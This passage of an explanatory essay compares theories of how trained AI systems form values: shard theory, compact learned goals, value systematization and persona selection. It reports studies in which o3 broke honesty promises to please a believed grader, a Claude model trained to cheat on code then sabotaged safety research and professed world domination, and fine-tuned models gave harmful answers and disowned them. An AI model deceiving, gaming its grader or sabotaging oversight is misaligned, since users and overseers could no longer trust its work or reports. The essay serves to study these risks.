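Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned copies of o3 on invented documents about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Some documents claimed that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others claimed the reverse. Each copy then had to either keep an explicit promise of honesty or break it to complete a coding task.

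The researchers used snapshots from a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points during training. On coding tasks, the model also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers.

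These results are evidence against the view that beliefs about reward play no part in what trained models do. The late snapshot also came close to meeting Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because it usually gave up the task when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. However, it did so by keeping a promise, which a model that valued honesty might also do. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

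They also think that whether a model seeks reward depends on the kind of input. A model might rely on habits of pleasing users in ordinary chat but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its reinforcement training. If so, the desire for reward would itself be a shard, with a large influence in some contexts and little in others.

### What shard theory forecasts

Reward usually coincides with many other things, so an agent should learn several partial goals rather than one. A weak shard for coins, alongside a much stronger tendency to go right, would explain why moved coins still had some influence on Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent.

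If a new situation activates no relevant shard, such an agent may do nothing useful, which looks like a loss of skill. If the situation activates the wrong shard, the agent may competently pursue the wrong thing, which is goal misgeneralization. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent kept following a bad guide despite the penalties. This would be goal misgeneralization of that kind if seeing a partner activated a tendency to follow. It is also what one would expect if reward had shaped the agent's behaviour without becoming its goal.

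The theory also gives some grounds for optimism, because an intended value can survive beside unintended ones and still affect decisions, whereas an agent with a single wrong goal may give the intended one no weight. Turner used this idea in a plan for training an AI to make diamonds. The AI would first learn the concept of a diamond, and rewarding it in varied situations would then build a shard around that concept. The difficulty is that training on diamonds alone produces an AI that is good at little else, while training that makes it generally capable will build many other shards.

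Shards could be easier to predict than an arbitrary patchwork, which takes 1,024 tests if there are ten features, each present or absent. If each feature instead adds a fixed amount to the preference for one of two actions, there are only eleven unknowns, counting the preference when no feature is present. Eleven well-chosen tests would then be enough if the tester can measure the strength of the preference and not just which action is chosen. This calculation would not hold if shards activated or suppressed one another.

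### Genes and the human brain

Much of the criticism concerns the theory as an account of people. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argues in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that it treats the newborn mind as nearly a blank slate. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a given population, that genetic differences account for. A 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies covered 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 0.49, with little effect from the family in which people grew up. The heritability of political values is about 0.4.

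Miller also thinks that if genes only set up a few rewards before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates. For many traits, their influence grows instead. The heritability of intelligence, for example, rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Brain-imaging studies also find genetic effects on structure throughout the cortex, which seems to conflict with the assumption that the cortex starts out random.

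Steven Byrnes, whose essay on learning in the brain probably influenced shard theory, answers that genes could make people's reward circuits differ. Someone's inborn rewards might make authoritarian ideas appealing, but a sheltered child would not encounter those ideas until later, so the heritability of that value would rise with age. Byrnes also stresses the word "locally", because the large-scale wiring of the cortex may be innate even though its detailed circuits start out untrained, just as an untrained image-recognition network already has a fixed arrangement of layers.

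In the same discussion, Pope guesses that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. He says shard theory is about how genes can influence values. It doesn't strongly predict how heritable values are, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. Turner makes a similar point using mathematical ability, which is heritable even though genes are unlikely to encode any mathematics.

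These replies address heritability well, because twin studies measure how much genes matter, not how they act. Miller's rejoinder in *The heritability of human values* is harder to answer. He says the genome can use regular features of the environment to build specific capacities, such as recognizing kin, without encoding every detail. If much of human motivation develops this way, the inborn part is less crude than Pope and Turner suppose, and a person's reward history is a poorer guide to their values. Turner acknowledges that he would trust the theory's account of human values less if the assumption of local randomness turned out to be wrong.

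Neuroscience supports the part of the theory that deals with conditioning. In experiments published in 2016, Anderson and colleagues had people search for circles of particular colours, some of which earned them money. The rewarded colours later captured people's attention, and the effect was stronger in those who released more dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. This is much what we would expect if a context activates a shard.

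But conditioning is only one form of learning. People adopt many of their long-term aims through imitation or from what others tell them, without first being rewarded for the behaviour. They can also direct their attention deliberately, as when someone on a diet reaches for juice and then chooses water. Pope and Turner could describe the diet as another shard, but they would still need to explain how a value learned through conversation overrides one built up by years of sweet drinks. Shard theory also implies that experience shapes values more than the learner's architecture does, but a dog brought up in a human family does not acquire human values.

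### From brains to networks

Daniel Filan, interviewing Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023), introduces shard theory as a perspective focused on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. This resemblance is a reason to take the theory seriously for AI, but the theory could be true of only humans or only AI. Networks have no genes, and programmers choose their reward functions, so the twin studies are not direct evidence about how a network forms goals.

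The assumption that causes the most trouble for the human theory holds for agents like those in CoinRun, whose weights start out random. But the later steps of the juice example require a learner that plans, and the published tests do not show that these agents plan. The assumption does not hold for a language model at the start of reinforcement learning, because pre-training has already given it concepts and ways of behaving. Reward may therefore strengthen an existing pattern instead of building one up from a single response.

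### What would count against the theory

Even sympathetic readers of the central essay wanted a mathematical definition. They asked how many neurons make up a shard, whether those neurons fire together, and whether training can move a neuron from one shard to another. Pope and Turner had no precise answers. Turner later wrote that he had burned out before getting past introductory material, and that he had not yet confirmed his basic suspicion that real systems develop several shards. His group then looked for shards in a network that solves mazes.

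Unless shards are defined, they can explain almost any behaviour after the fact. If an agent fetches the coin, one can say that its coin shard was active, and if it runs past, that another shard had more influence. Perfectly consistent behaviour also fits, since one shard may dominate the others or have merged with them. Defenders answer that a shard has to come from reinforcement in contexts the agent encountered, so it cannot be invented at will. This constrains the theory only if the forecaster works out the shards from the training record before seeing the test.

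Turner has made two predictions that could fail. The first is that standard reinforcement learning, without special prompting or demonstrations, will not produce a system that both prefers reward over task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tries to influence the reward signal itself. The second would fail only if such a system appeared and there was also evidence that it was not just imitating what it had read about misbehaving AI. The results for o3 refute neither prediction, because the model did not interfere with its grader. A system that refuted both would count against the claim about reward, but it would not disprove the claim that values come in shards.

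The theory also implies that the order of an agent's experiences strongly affects which values it forms. To test this, researchers could train many copies of an agent on the same levels in different orders. If the copies behaved alike in new situations, that would be evidence against the theory.

Another experiment could test the role of context more directly by rewarding an agent for collecting coins in green levels and gems in blue ones, then making it choose between a coin and a gem against each background. If context activates its goals, the agent should choose coins more often on green than on blue. An agent with a fixed preference for one object would choose the same way on both. If the background made no difference, a defender of the view could still say that the only trigger was the sight of a coin or a gem, so researchers would have to specify the triggers in advance.

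## The view that learned values are, or become, one compact rule

An agent that chose coins over gems against every background might have one short rule for what to pursue. Some researchers expect training to produce such goals directly, because short solutions have advantages over long ones. Others expect values to begin as a patchwork, much as shard theory describes, and later reduce to a few broad principles.

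### Search as a compact policy

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known argument for the direct route. It considers networks that are themselves optimizers, meaning that they search through possible plans for one that scores well on an internally represented objective. A short objective is a rule-like goal. The search works out what the objective requires in each situation, so the network doesn't need to store a response for each one.

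For example, a list of every turn through a long maze takes many words, but a general method for finding a path takes few and works in any maze. A training process that favours short descriptions might therefore produce the general method even if the agent saw only one maze.

Varied tasks should have a similar effect. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy, and training can apply P bits of optimization in total. It can divide all P bits among responses tuned to particular situations. Alternatively, it can spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure that contributes x bits in whatever situation the agent meets. The optimization behind each decision is then

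(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and it takes 400 of them to build a search that supplies 10 bits for each kind of situation. With 10 kinds of situation, tuning alone supplies 100 bits for each, while tuning plus search supplies 70. With 100 kinds, tuning alone supplies 10 bits for each, while tuning plus search supplies 16. In this example, adding search supplies more bits once there are more than 40 kinds of situation.

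The argument relies heavily on the assumption that every situation needs its own policy, which is not true of CoinRun. A habit of jumping at gaps works in all 100,000 of its training levels, so N may be small even though the levels look diverse.

Hubinger and colleagues call the model's assumptions questionable and offer theoretical considerations rather than experiments. They also thought many networks of the time were better off as collections of tuned heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train them than to run them. So the argument applies best to systems that face varied tasks and have time to search. Language models that reason at length before answering fit this description better than most networks of 2019 did.

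### Simple goals that nobody intended

A compact goal can still be the wrong one. In another of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that wants to press the button as often as possible behaves exactly like an agent that wants as much light as possible, so rewarding the light can produce either goal.

They expect several unintended goals to be simpler than any goal that reliably matches the intended one, because there are so many unintended goals. They illustrate this with human evolution. Pain and hunger are easy for an organism to detect, whereas a child who cared only about spreading her genes would have to work out that stubbing her toe slightly lowers her chances of reproducing twenty years later.

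Ngo and colleagues apply similar reasoning to language models. A goal with few restrictions, such as "follow instructions", may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English". InstructGPT learned to follow English instructions during fine-tuning and then followed French ones too. A broad rule would explain this, but so would case-like learning in a network that already represents a French request much like its English equivalent.

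Ngo and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that policies tend to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. Acquiring resources helps with many tasks, for instance, so training might reinforce it as a goal in its own right. But they also allow for policies that learn several goals rather than a single rule, and for narrow exceptions that cover the few cases where a goal and reward don't match.

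### When a rule is cheaper than its cases

Whether a rule is simpler than a list of cases depends on how many cases there are. Suppose a network needs 20 bits to store its response to each kind of case. A rule that covers the same cases needs 500 bits, 300 for its criterion and 200 for ten exceptions. A list of n cases takes 20n bits, so the rule is shorter when there are more than 25 cases. At 100 cases, the list takes 2,000 bits and the rule still takes 500.

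This calculation is not enough to predict which rule the network will learn, because several different rules may each take about 500 bits to describe. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" are both short, so comparing either with a list of cases does not distinguish between them.

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, also need not find the most compact solution. It makes small changes, each of which should improve performance a little. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it helps. A partly built rule may be useless for the same reason, while a list of cases can improve performance with each case added. A network could therefore keep adding to its list long after a rule would have been more compact.

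### Counting the goals that fit

If many rules fit the training data, one might try to predict the outcome by counting them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general form of such arguments: we are drawing from a space with many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Far more goals are unintended than intended, so by this reasoning training will probably produce an unintended one.

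In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticize a version of the argument about scheming, in which an AI feigns good behaviour while pursuing ulterior goals. They show that the same reasoning would lead us to expect neural networks to fail at ordinary tasks. For example, a network can learn to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and the number of functions that answer all 992 correctly has more than 430 million digits. Almost none of these functions gets even half of the other problems right, yet networks trained on this task generalize to new problems.

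Networks can represent solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to find such solutions. These networks did little better than chance on new data, and many had weights close to those of a network that ordinary training had brought to 98.5% accuracy.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome unless there is a reason to favour some. The result depends on how the outcomes are divided. If we treat a die's six faces as equally likely, each has a one-in-six chance. If we instead treat all its possible orientations as equally likely, we would predict that it almost always comes to rest on a corner, which almost never happens.

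Evan Hubinger and others answered that one should count the programs that could produce each behaviour, not the behaviours. One commenter on the essay said that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing, because a short specification leaves more bits free to take any value. Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long. The rule in the worked example takes up 500 bits and leaves 500 free, so 2⁵⁰⁰ programs implement it. The list of 30 cases takes up 600 bits, which leaves 2⁴⁰⁰ programs, and that figure already covers everything they might do on unfamiliar inputs. The rule therefore has 2¹⁰⁰ times as many programs as the list, and counting no longer implies that networks will merely memorize.

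This reply answers the objection about addition, but it doesn't show which rule a network will learn. If the intended rule and nine unintended ones each need 500 bits, the intended rule accounts for a tenth of the programs. If one of the unintended rules is ten bits shorter, it accounts for 1,024 times as many programs as any of the others. The prediction depends on description lengths that nobody has measured in a real network.

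It is also unclear what we should measure when we call something simple. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming Belrose and Pope criticize, finds discussions of simplicity often too vague about what the word means and in what sense training selects for it. Hubinger uses it to mean the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm. Belrose and Pope observe that if we choose the coding language so that likely solutions get short codes, "simple" just means "likely" and no longer explains why a solution is likely.

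In the later discussion of the essay, a reviewer cited CoinRun, where failures dropped when researchers moved the coin in a few training levels. Astronomically many strange policies also fit those levels, but training did not find them, presumably because they are more complicated than "get the coin". Another commenter replied that unintended generalizations far outweigh intended ones even after weighting by simplicity. The reviewer's point is convincing for a goal that is short to state and easy to distinguish from the alternatives in training. But for a goal such as honesty, we don't know how long the description is or how many alternatives are shorter to describe.

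More fundamentally, Belrose and Pope argue that a network may not have a goal in the required sense. On their view, it learns many context-dependent heuristics, and people describe the resulting behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. Even an explicit objective may not have the expected effect. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many operation plans, rates each for the risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the one with the lowest rating. Given enough plans, it would probably pick one that exploits flaws in the rating, such as constantly cleaning the operating room and never operating, but it would not start plotting against potential litigants.

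The example is a good reason not to predict behaviour from the name of an internal objective. However, a forecaster who uses the rating that the system actually computes can still predict the choice from the short criterion "lowest rating". Belrose and Pope also argue that training only has to produce systems that behave well in situations they are likely to encounter. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary use, but it does not help predict behaviour off-distribution.

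### From many values to few

In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo describes how an agent could develop a compact goal from its earlier values. In the process he calls value systematization, the agent comes to represent those values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Physicists did something similar with their beliefs when they recognized Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest example for values is utilitarianism. A person who begins with ordinary moral intuitions comes to care mainly about total welfare, and then values honesty only as a way of promoting it.

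Ngo expects an advanced AI to begin with values close to the strategies that earned it reward. If those values include obedience and human morality, it might systematize them into a goal of doing what people would have wanted in some idealized setting. Human morality and a habit of coordinating with other AIs might become benevolence toward other agents. He considers both outcomes helpful. But an AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiles of resources might end up valuing power over the world, and a desire for emotional connections with people might become a desire for influence over them.

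How far systematization goes depends on the balance between simplicity and what Ngo calls conservatism, the preservation of existing values and goals. Utilitarians put simplicity first and accept some conclusions that most people reject. In other areas, such as taste in food, people hardly systematize at all. In a network, conservatism could come from the small steps of gradient descent or from the difficulty of changing earlier layers. The bias toward simple functions and weight decay, a technique that keeps weights small during training, both work against conservatism. Ngo expects early AIs of human-level generality to be more conservative than people, because large networks have less need to economize than brains do.

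He sums up his idea as "grokking values". Grokking occurs when a network that already fits its training data suddenly gets much better at new cases after much more training. In modular addition, for example, a network may first memorize the sums it has seen and only much later find a method that works for all sums. The standard explanation is that training keeps favouring simpler solutions even after training errors have almost disappeared.

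The comparison makes a late change in values plausible, but it supports the rest of the idea less well. The simple method of addition gives the correct answers to new sums, but there is no comparable standard for the right way to simplify obedience and curiosity. A network can also become very accurate without ever finding a single rule. Llama3-8B gets most of its arithmetic right with the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found. One of Ngo's commenters suggests that GPT models systematized addition, because early ones could add only some two-digit numbers and GPT-3 could add them all, but heuristics could also explain that improvement. If compression can remain incomplete in arithmetic, where a short exact rule exists, we shouldn't assume that it will be complete for values.

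### Simple for whom?

How simple a value is depends on the concepts an agent already uses to understand the world. "Do what God wants" is a simple aim for a believer but a bizarre one for someone who believes in no god. In the worked example, the rule's criterion took 300 bits to specify. If the network's model of the world already contained the main concept, the criterion might take only 100 bits. The whole rule would then take 300 bits, and it would be shorter than the list once there were more than 15 cases, instead of more than 25.

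Ngo uses this point to question a well-known scenario in which an AI's values become so simple that it fills the universe with some tiny molecular shape. Even a superintelligent system would probably model the world at many scales, so "power" might be about as simple for it as the molecular shape, and "human flourishing" might not be much more complicated. Both are also closer than the molecular shape to the values it started with.

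Ngo also acknowledges that a simpler value can require more complicated strategies. A rule against lying settles most cases at once, whereas a utilitarian has to estimate the consequences of each lie. If the network has to store what it needs for those estimates, its total description may not get shorter. Ngo thinks resolving this difficulty will take a better notion of simplicity than anyone has yet.

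Values can also become narrower, a process he calls value concretization. Suppose an AI values acquiring resources, and developers then fine-tune it in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money earns just as much reward there, so if "money" is also simpler to represent, the broader value may disappear. Something similar happens when people start out wanting a successful career and end up wanting one particular achievement.

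The two processes can work together. If an AI merges all but one of its values into a single principle, keeping the remaining value separate adds disproportionate complexity, and the AI may lose it. Concretization could also make scheming less likely. An AI that behaves well only as a means to a hidden goal has to represent both the goal and the plan. If the hidden goal rarely affects its actions, dropping it and valuing good behaviour directly might be simpler.

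### Why would an agent change its values?

In the comments on Ngo's post, Thane Ruthenis, who had earlier proposed a similar account, doubts that agents would systematize their values without a special drive to do so. If someone values X, Y and Z for their own sake, discovering a simple W that generates all three gives them no reason to care about W instead. And people seem to systematize mainly when they do moral philosophy, which has little in common with gradient descent.

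Ruthenis's earlier account proposed such a drive. Training first builds behaviours that each serve the training objective only in their own context. Once the system can plan, it needs a goal, but it may have no concept of the training objective, just as Stone Age humans had no concept of genetic fitness. Training might therefore instil a drive to work out what the earlier behaviours were jointly for and to pursue that. The resulting goal would be close to the training objective but not identical to it.

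Ruthenis still finds this plausible but now prefers a simpler explanation, in which agents reason about the world at several levels of detail and translate their values from one level to another. If u(d) is the value of a detailed situation d, then the value of a summary e is the average value of the situations it might stand for:

u′(e) = E[u(d) | e]

Someone who cares about Alice and Bob and often thinks about large groups will find it convenient to use the summary "I like people". An ideal agent would keep using this summary only as a shortcut for promoting Alice and Bob's welfare. But human values change throughout life, and people who reason mostly about large groups come to value the summary for its own sake. Concretization is the reverse process, in which a general value is translated into more specific ones.

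Ngo replies that the lower levels often don't survive unchanged. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that organisms suited their environments, and evolutionary theory replaced that idea rather than summarizing it. To isolate the disagreement, the two discuss a person who wants a particular gear in a machine to keep turning. Ruthenis sees no reason why learning what the whole machine does should change this wish. Ngo thinks the person might come to care about whichever gear drives the piston, and be happy to see the original replaced by a copy. Ruthenis would say the person had discovered what they valued all along.

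Whichever description is right, an observer who had watched the person protect the gear would be surprised to see it replaced. The disagreement matters in practice when a broad value conflicts with the values it came from. Someone who has learned to reason about "people" will still protect Alice at the expense of many strangers if the original values survive, but will count her as one person among many if the broad value has replaced them.

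Another commenter asked Ngo why an agent would not simply follow whichever value feels stronger at the moment, as people do all the time. Ruthenis had similarly suggested that an agent could score each option on both values and add the scores. Ngo replied to Ruthenis that two moral rules clash in only a small part of the situations they cover, and that when they do, the result depends heavily on weights that nothing has fixed. He expects capable minds to notice and correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense.

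This answer is incomplete, because following the stronger feeling always produces a decision, though the decision can change with the wording or the setting. That inconsistency creates pressure to systematize only if the agent does worse because of it. Training that rewards consistent answers would create such pressure, as would long projects in which a later choice can undo an earlier one. An agent that handles short, unrelated tasks might never systematize its values.

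Experience can also make rules more complicated. One commenter quotes the chess player Josh Waitzkin as saying that the principles he had learned gradually became less rigid and gathered exceptions. An agent might handle conflicting values similarly, by noting that one outweighs the other in a particular kind of situation. A second commenter objected that chess has an overriding aim, to win, which already systematizes everything else. But a player who knows this aim still has to judge each position, and the first commenter thinks that the mind learns from feedback in much the same way whether or not the feedback reflects an objective result.

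A compact rule saves space only if enough cases follow it. The rule in the worked example had ten exceptions. If 90 of the 100 cases were exceptions, the rule and its exceptions would take 300 + 90 × 20 = 2,100 bits, while a list of all the cases would take 2,000.

Some commenters doubt that even the standard human examples are genuine. One says that many self-described hardcore utilitarians look more like people whose verbal reasoning conflicts with the rest of their minds. Another compares a stated principle to a map with the old values still underneath, and says that a person who follows the map against those values will feel bad about it. If language models are similar, a model could consistently state one principle while its actions still depended on a patchwork of values.

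### Steady behaviour, then a shift

Ngo calls value systematization very speculative. If it does happen, an agent's record is a less reliable guide to its future behaviour. The agent may respond in familiar ways for a long time, while its values are still a patchwork, and then change when a broader principle replaces them. Its ordinary good behaviour might give little warning of that change, just as training error in grokking gives little warning of the improvement on new cases.

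A new situation could also set off the change. Ngo compares this to a politician who promises, perhaps sincerely, to govern well, but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. Much of the agent's behaviour could stay the same afterwards, because an agent that once valued honesty for its own sake may stay honest as a means to something else. Its behaviour would differ only where lying served the new aim better.

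Researchers could look for such a change by saving copies of a model throughout training and testing each copy on the same set of value conflicts that the training data do not settle. The model's choices should become less sensitive to wording and setting, perhaps suddenly, if the patchwork is turning into a rule, and more sensitive if it is gathering exceptions. A model that found a compact goal directly, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest is possible, should be consistent as soon as it can understand the conflicts.

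Comparing separately trained copies would also help, since several rules can be about equally compact. One copy might settle on benevolence and another on influence, even if both had behaved alike before then. A forecaster could then list the likely outcomes but not predict which one a new copy would reach. None of these tests would detect an agent that systematizes its values only after deployment, when it meets a problem its existing values do not resolve.

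## The view that training selects a character the model already knows

A language model could also have compact values without having formed them by simplifying an earlier patchwork of values. Its pre-training text is full of people, real and fictional, whose values come in familiar combinations, and fine-tuning might only have to select one of these characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this view in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they credit the underlying idea to earlier writers.

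To predict text well, a network has to model the people in it. For example, after pre-training alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a story in which David secretly wants the job Linda is applying for and gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues use the term "persona" for a character that a model has learned to simulate this way.

Such a model can already act as a simple assistant. Developers give it the transcript of a conversation between a user and a character called the Assistant, and it writes the Assistant's next reply. In post-training, they adjust the network to make these replies more helpful and less harmful. One part of this work, character training, targets personality and values directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes character training as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. According to the persona selection model, post-training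 refines the Assistant without changing its basic nature, and new skills, such as using the syntax for operating software tools, become things the Assistant knows how to do.

Choosing a character can take very little information, even if the character is very complicated, because pre-training has already stored the details. In the worked example of lists and rules, a network needed 20 bits to store its response to one kind of case. If it could simulate a million characters, all equally likely, 20 bits would also be enough to pick one, and that choice would affect its responses in every kind of case.

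A character's behaviour can still vary a lot with the situation. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compares characters that run on the same model and differ only in their written descriptions. The characters' advice had a common core, to which each character added if-then responses to particular situations. Psychologists describe human personality in a similar way. A few bits can select a character whose behaviour depends on many features, so a persona is not necessarily a rule-like goal. A forecaster who knows what people of that sort tend to do can still predict the character's behaviour.

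### Training examples as evidence

Marks and colleagues describe post-training as updating a probability distribution over possible Assistants. An example pairs an input x with an output y, and it favours the characters who would have been likely to answer x with y. For a malicious and a benign Assistant, Bayes' rule gives

new odds of malice = old odds of malice × P(y | x, malicious) / P(y | x, benign)

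Suppose, for illustration, that the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is benign, and that a malicious Assistant is 100 times more likely to produce a certain harmful output that nobody requested. Training on one example of that output brings the odds to 99 to 100, or about even. But if the user asked for the output, perhaps to teach a class on computer security, a benign Assistant would be about as likely to provide it as a malicious one, so the odds stay near 99 to 1.

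This is the rationale for inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training prompts to request the unwanted behaviour explicitly. Anthropic's short summary, *The persona selection model*, compares it to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. This is an example of emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Asking for the cheating during training prevented the broader misbehaviour.

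Shard theory can also explain the remedy, because a response rewarded only when a user requests it should become tied to such requests. It less easily explains why cheating led to sabotage, since the two situations have little in common.

The calculation can't be taken literally, because models fine-tuned on many unrequested examples still give plenty of harmless answers. The calculation implies that a second such example would bring the odds to about 100 to 1 in favour of malice, and that a few more would make malice practically certain. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that each training step changes the network much less than a full update would. Another is that a character who is malicious only when writing code would explain all the examples equally well. Coding examples can't distinguish this character from one who is malicious everywhere, so the outcome depends on which one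 had the higher probability in the network before fine-tuning.

### Traits that come as a package

The best evidence for the view comes from models that acquire traits absent from their fine-tuning data. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, claiming, for example, that the United States has 38 states. A compact rule such as "write as people did in the 19th century" would explain this just as well.

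The same research group's experiment with the Terminator films is harder to explain with such a rule. The researchers fine-tuned a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model behaved like that film's evil Terminator. A rule that summarised the good Terminator's responses would not produce this behaviour, so the model must have drawn on what it had read about the films.

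Training a model on descriptions of a behavior can also change how it acts, even without demonstrations. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when a prompt told it to respond as Pangolin. Shard theory has no obvious explanation for this result.

Models' everyday behaviour is weaker evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with half a sentence about its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues doubt that post-training encouraged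 such a goal. But a network trained on human writing might produce human-sounding phrases without simulating a stable character, and the half-sentence prompted a stock answer.

### Looking for characters inside the network

Sparse autoencoders break a network's activity into separate features, which researchers can strengthen or suppress. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used them to find a "toxic persona" feature that is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Misaligned behaviour became more common when they strengthened this feature and rarer when they suppressed it. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activity of several models that tracks how strongly they express the Assistant character. The same direction exists before post-training, when it appears to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant.

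Later studies also found that models reuse what they learned in pre-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for four traits from early versions of OLMo-3-7B, and these directions still changed the finished model's behaviour. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers detect emotional content equally well in base models, which have had only pre-training, and in models tuned to follow instructions.

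*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results. Strengthening individual features in aligned models induced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering also brought misaligned models close to normal. However, relevant content in the training text was not enough to cause emergent misalignment. The structure of the responses, or phrasing typical of model-written text, was also important. This fits poorly with the persona selection model, because bad advice should suggest much the same character regardless of its format.

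Marks and colleagues acknowledge that features reused from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may overlook the new ones. A direction for a single trait also captures much less than a whole character. If researchers can adjust malice and flattery separately, the network may contain something more like a collection of shards than a single character.

Some of the evidence for this view is only correlational. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses a study in which training data written in character caused stronger and more transferable misalignment than data that was merely wrong. This result supports the persona view, but the study did not alter the network's persona representations to test whether they caused the behaviour.

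### Does the character hold together?

If fine-tuning selects a character, the model's behaviour should match how it describes itself. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six narrow kinds of harmful data. They showed each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled. Copies trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports chose the misaligned AI in 96–100% of trials. Copies trained on insecure code, or on bad legal or security advice, chose the aligned AI every time, even though they also gave harmful answers.

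The copies trained on insecure code, legal advice and security advice also tended to disown their harmful answers. When the insecure-code copy was asked to pick its own response from a pair, it chose correctly 97% of the time when its response was fairly harmless and 14% of the time when its response was very harmful. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthened the traits behind harmful behaviour but not those behind self-description. A dishonest character might also deny what it had done, so the result does not refute the persona selection model. But the persona selection model did not predict which kinds of training would produce the denials.

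Harmful fine-tuning may also damage a network's ability to simulate characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different characters. Before fine-tuning, 19% of GPT-4o's answers were at the ends of the scale. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent, though much of this effect appeared after training on secure code too. Harmful training therefore seems to make characters cruder and less stable, as well as changing which one the model plays. If so, a forecaster who correctly identified the character would still make more mistakes in predicting the model's behavior.

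### Explanations that fit too easily

Some model behaviour does not seem to fit any character. When a user asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was correct, answered that it was not, and then corrected itself. Researchers can also find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the model simulating a character poorly. Similarly, a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C might have a character say so, and would still be writing that character. This explanation is reasonable for errors in arithmetic, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any odd behaviour could be a flaw in the simulation.

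A LessWrong commenter on *the persona selection model* thinks most of the essay's evidence could have supported its theory whichever way it came out. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if training on such code had not made models malicious, the theory could have explained that too. The worked illustration left out the possibility of a careless character. If a careless character starts out nine times as likely as a malicious one, but is half as likely to produce a given security flaw, then after one example of the flaw it is still 4.5 times as likely.

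One of the essay's authors replied that what matters is whether malice becomes more common than before fine-tuning. The training examples are also stranger than ordinary careless code. The author estimated that about a sixth of them insert, unprompted, a command that gives everyone full access to a file. The commenter conceded that the bird-name result would be harder to explain away, but still wanted surprising predictions made in advance. The request is fair, especially because judgements about what "sort of person" would do something are flexible.

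### What else might be in control

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether understanding the Assistant character would be enough to predict an AI assistant's behaviour. Some people picture the network as a shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask while pursuing its own goals. At the other extreme is the view that the network is like an operating system, which runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own.

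Between these extremes, post-training might build a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could simulate a character who lies, or it could switch to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, no simulated character is lying, so a test for dishonest traits might miss the deception. A model that switched this way would have a conditional policy, which behaves differently on recognisably different kinds of input, and each character would explain only part of that policy.

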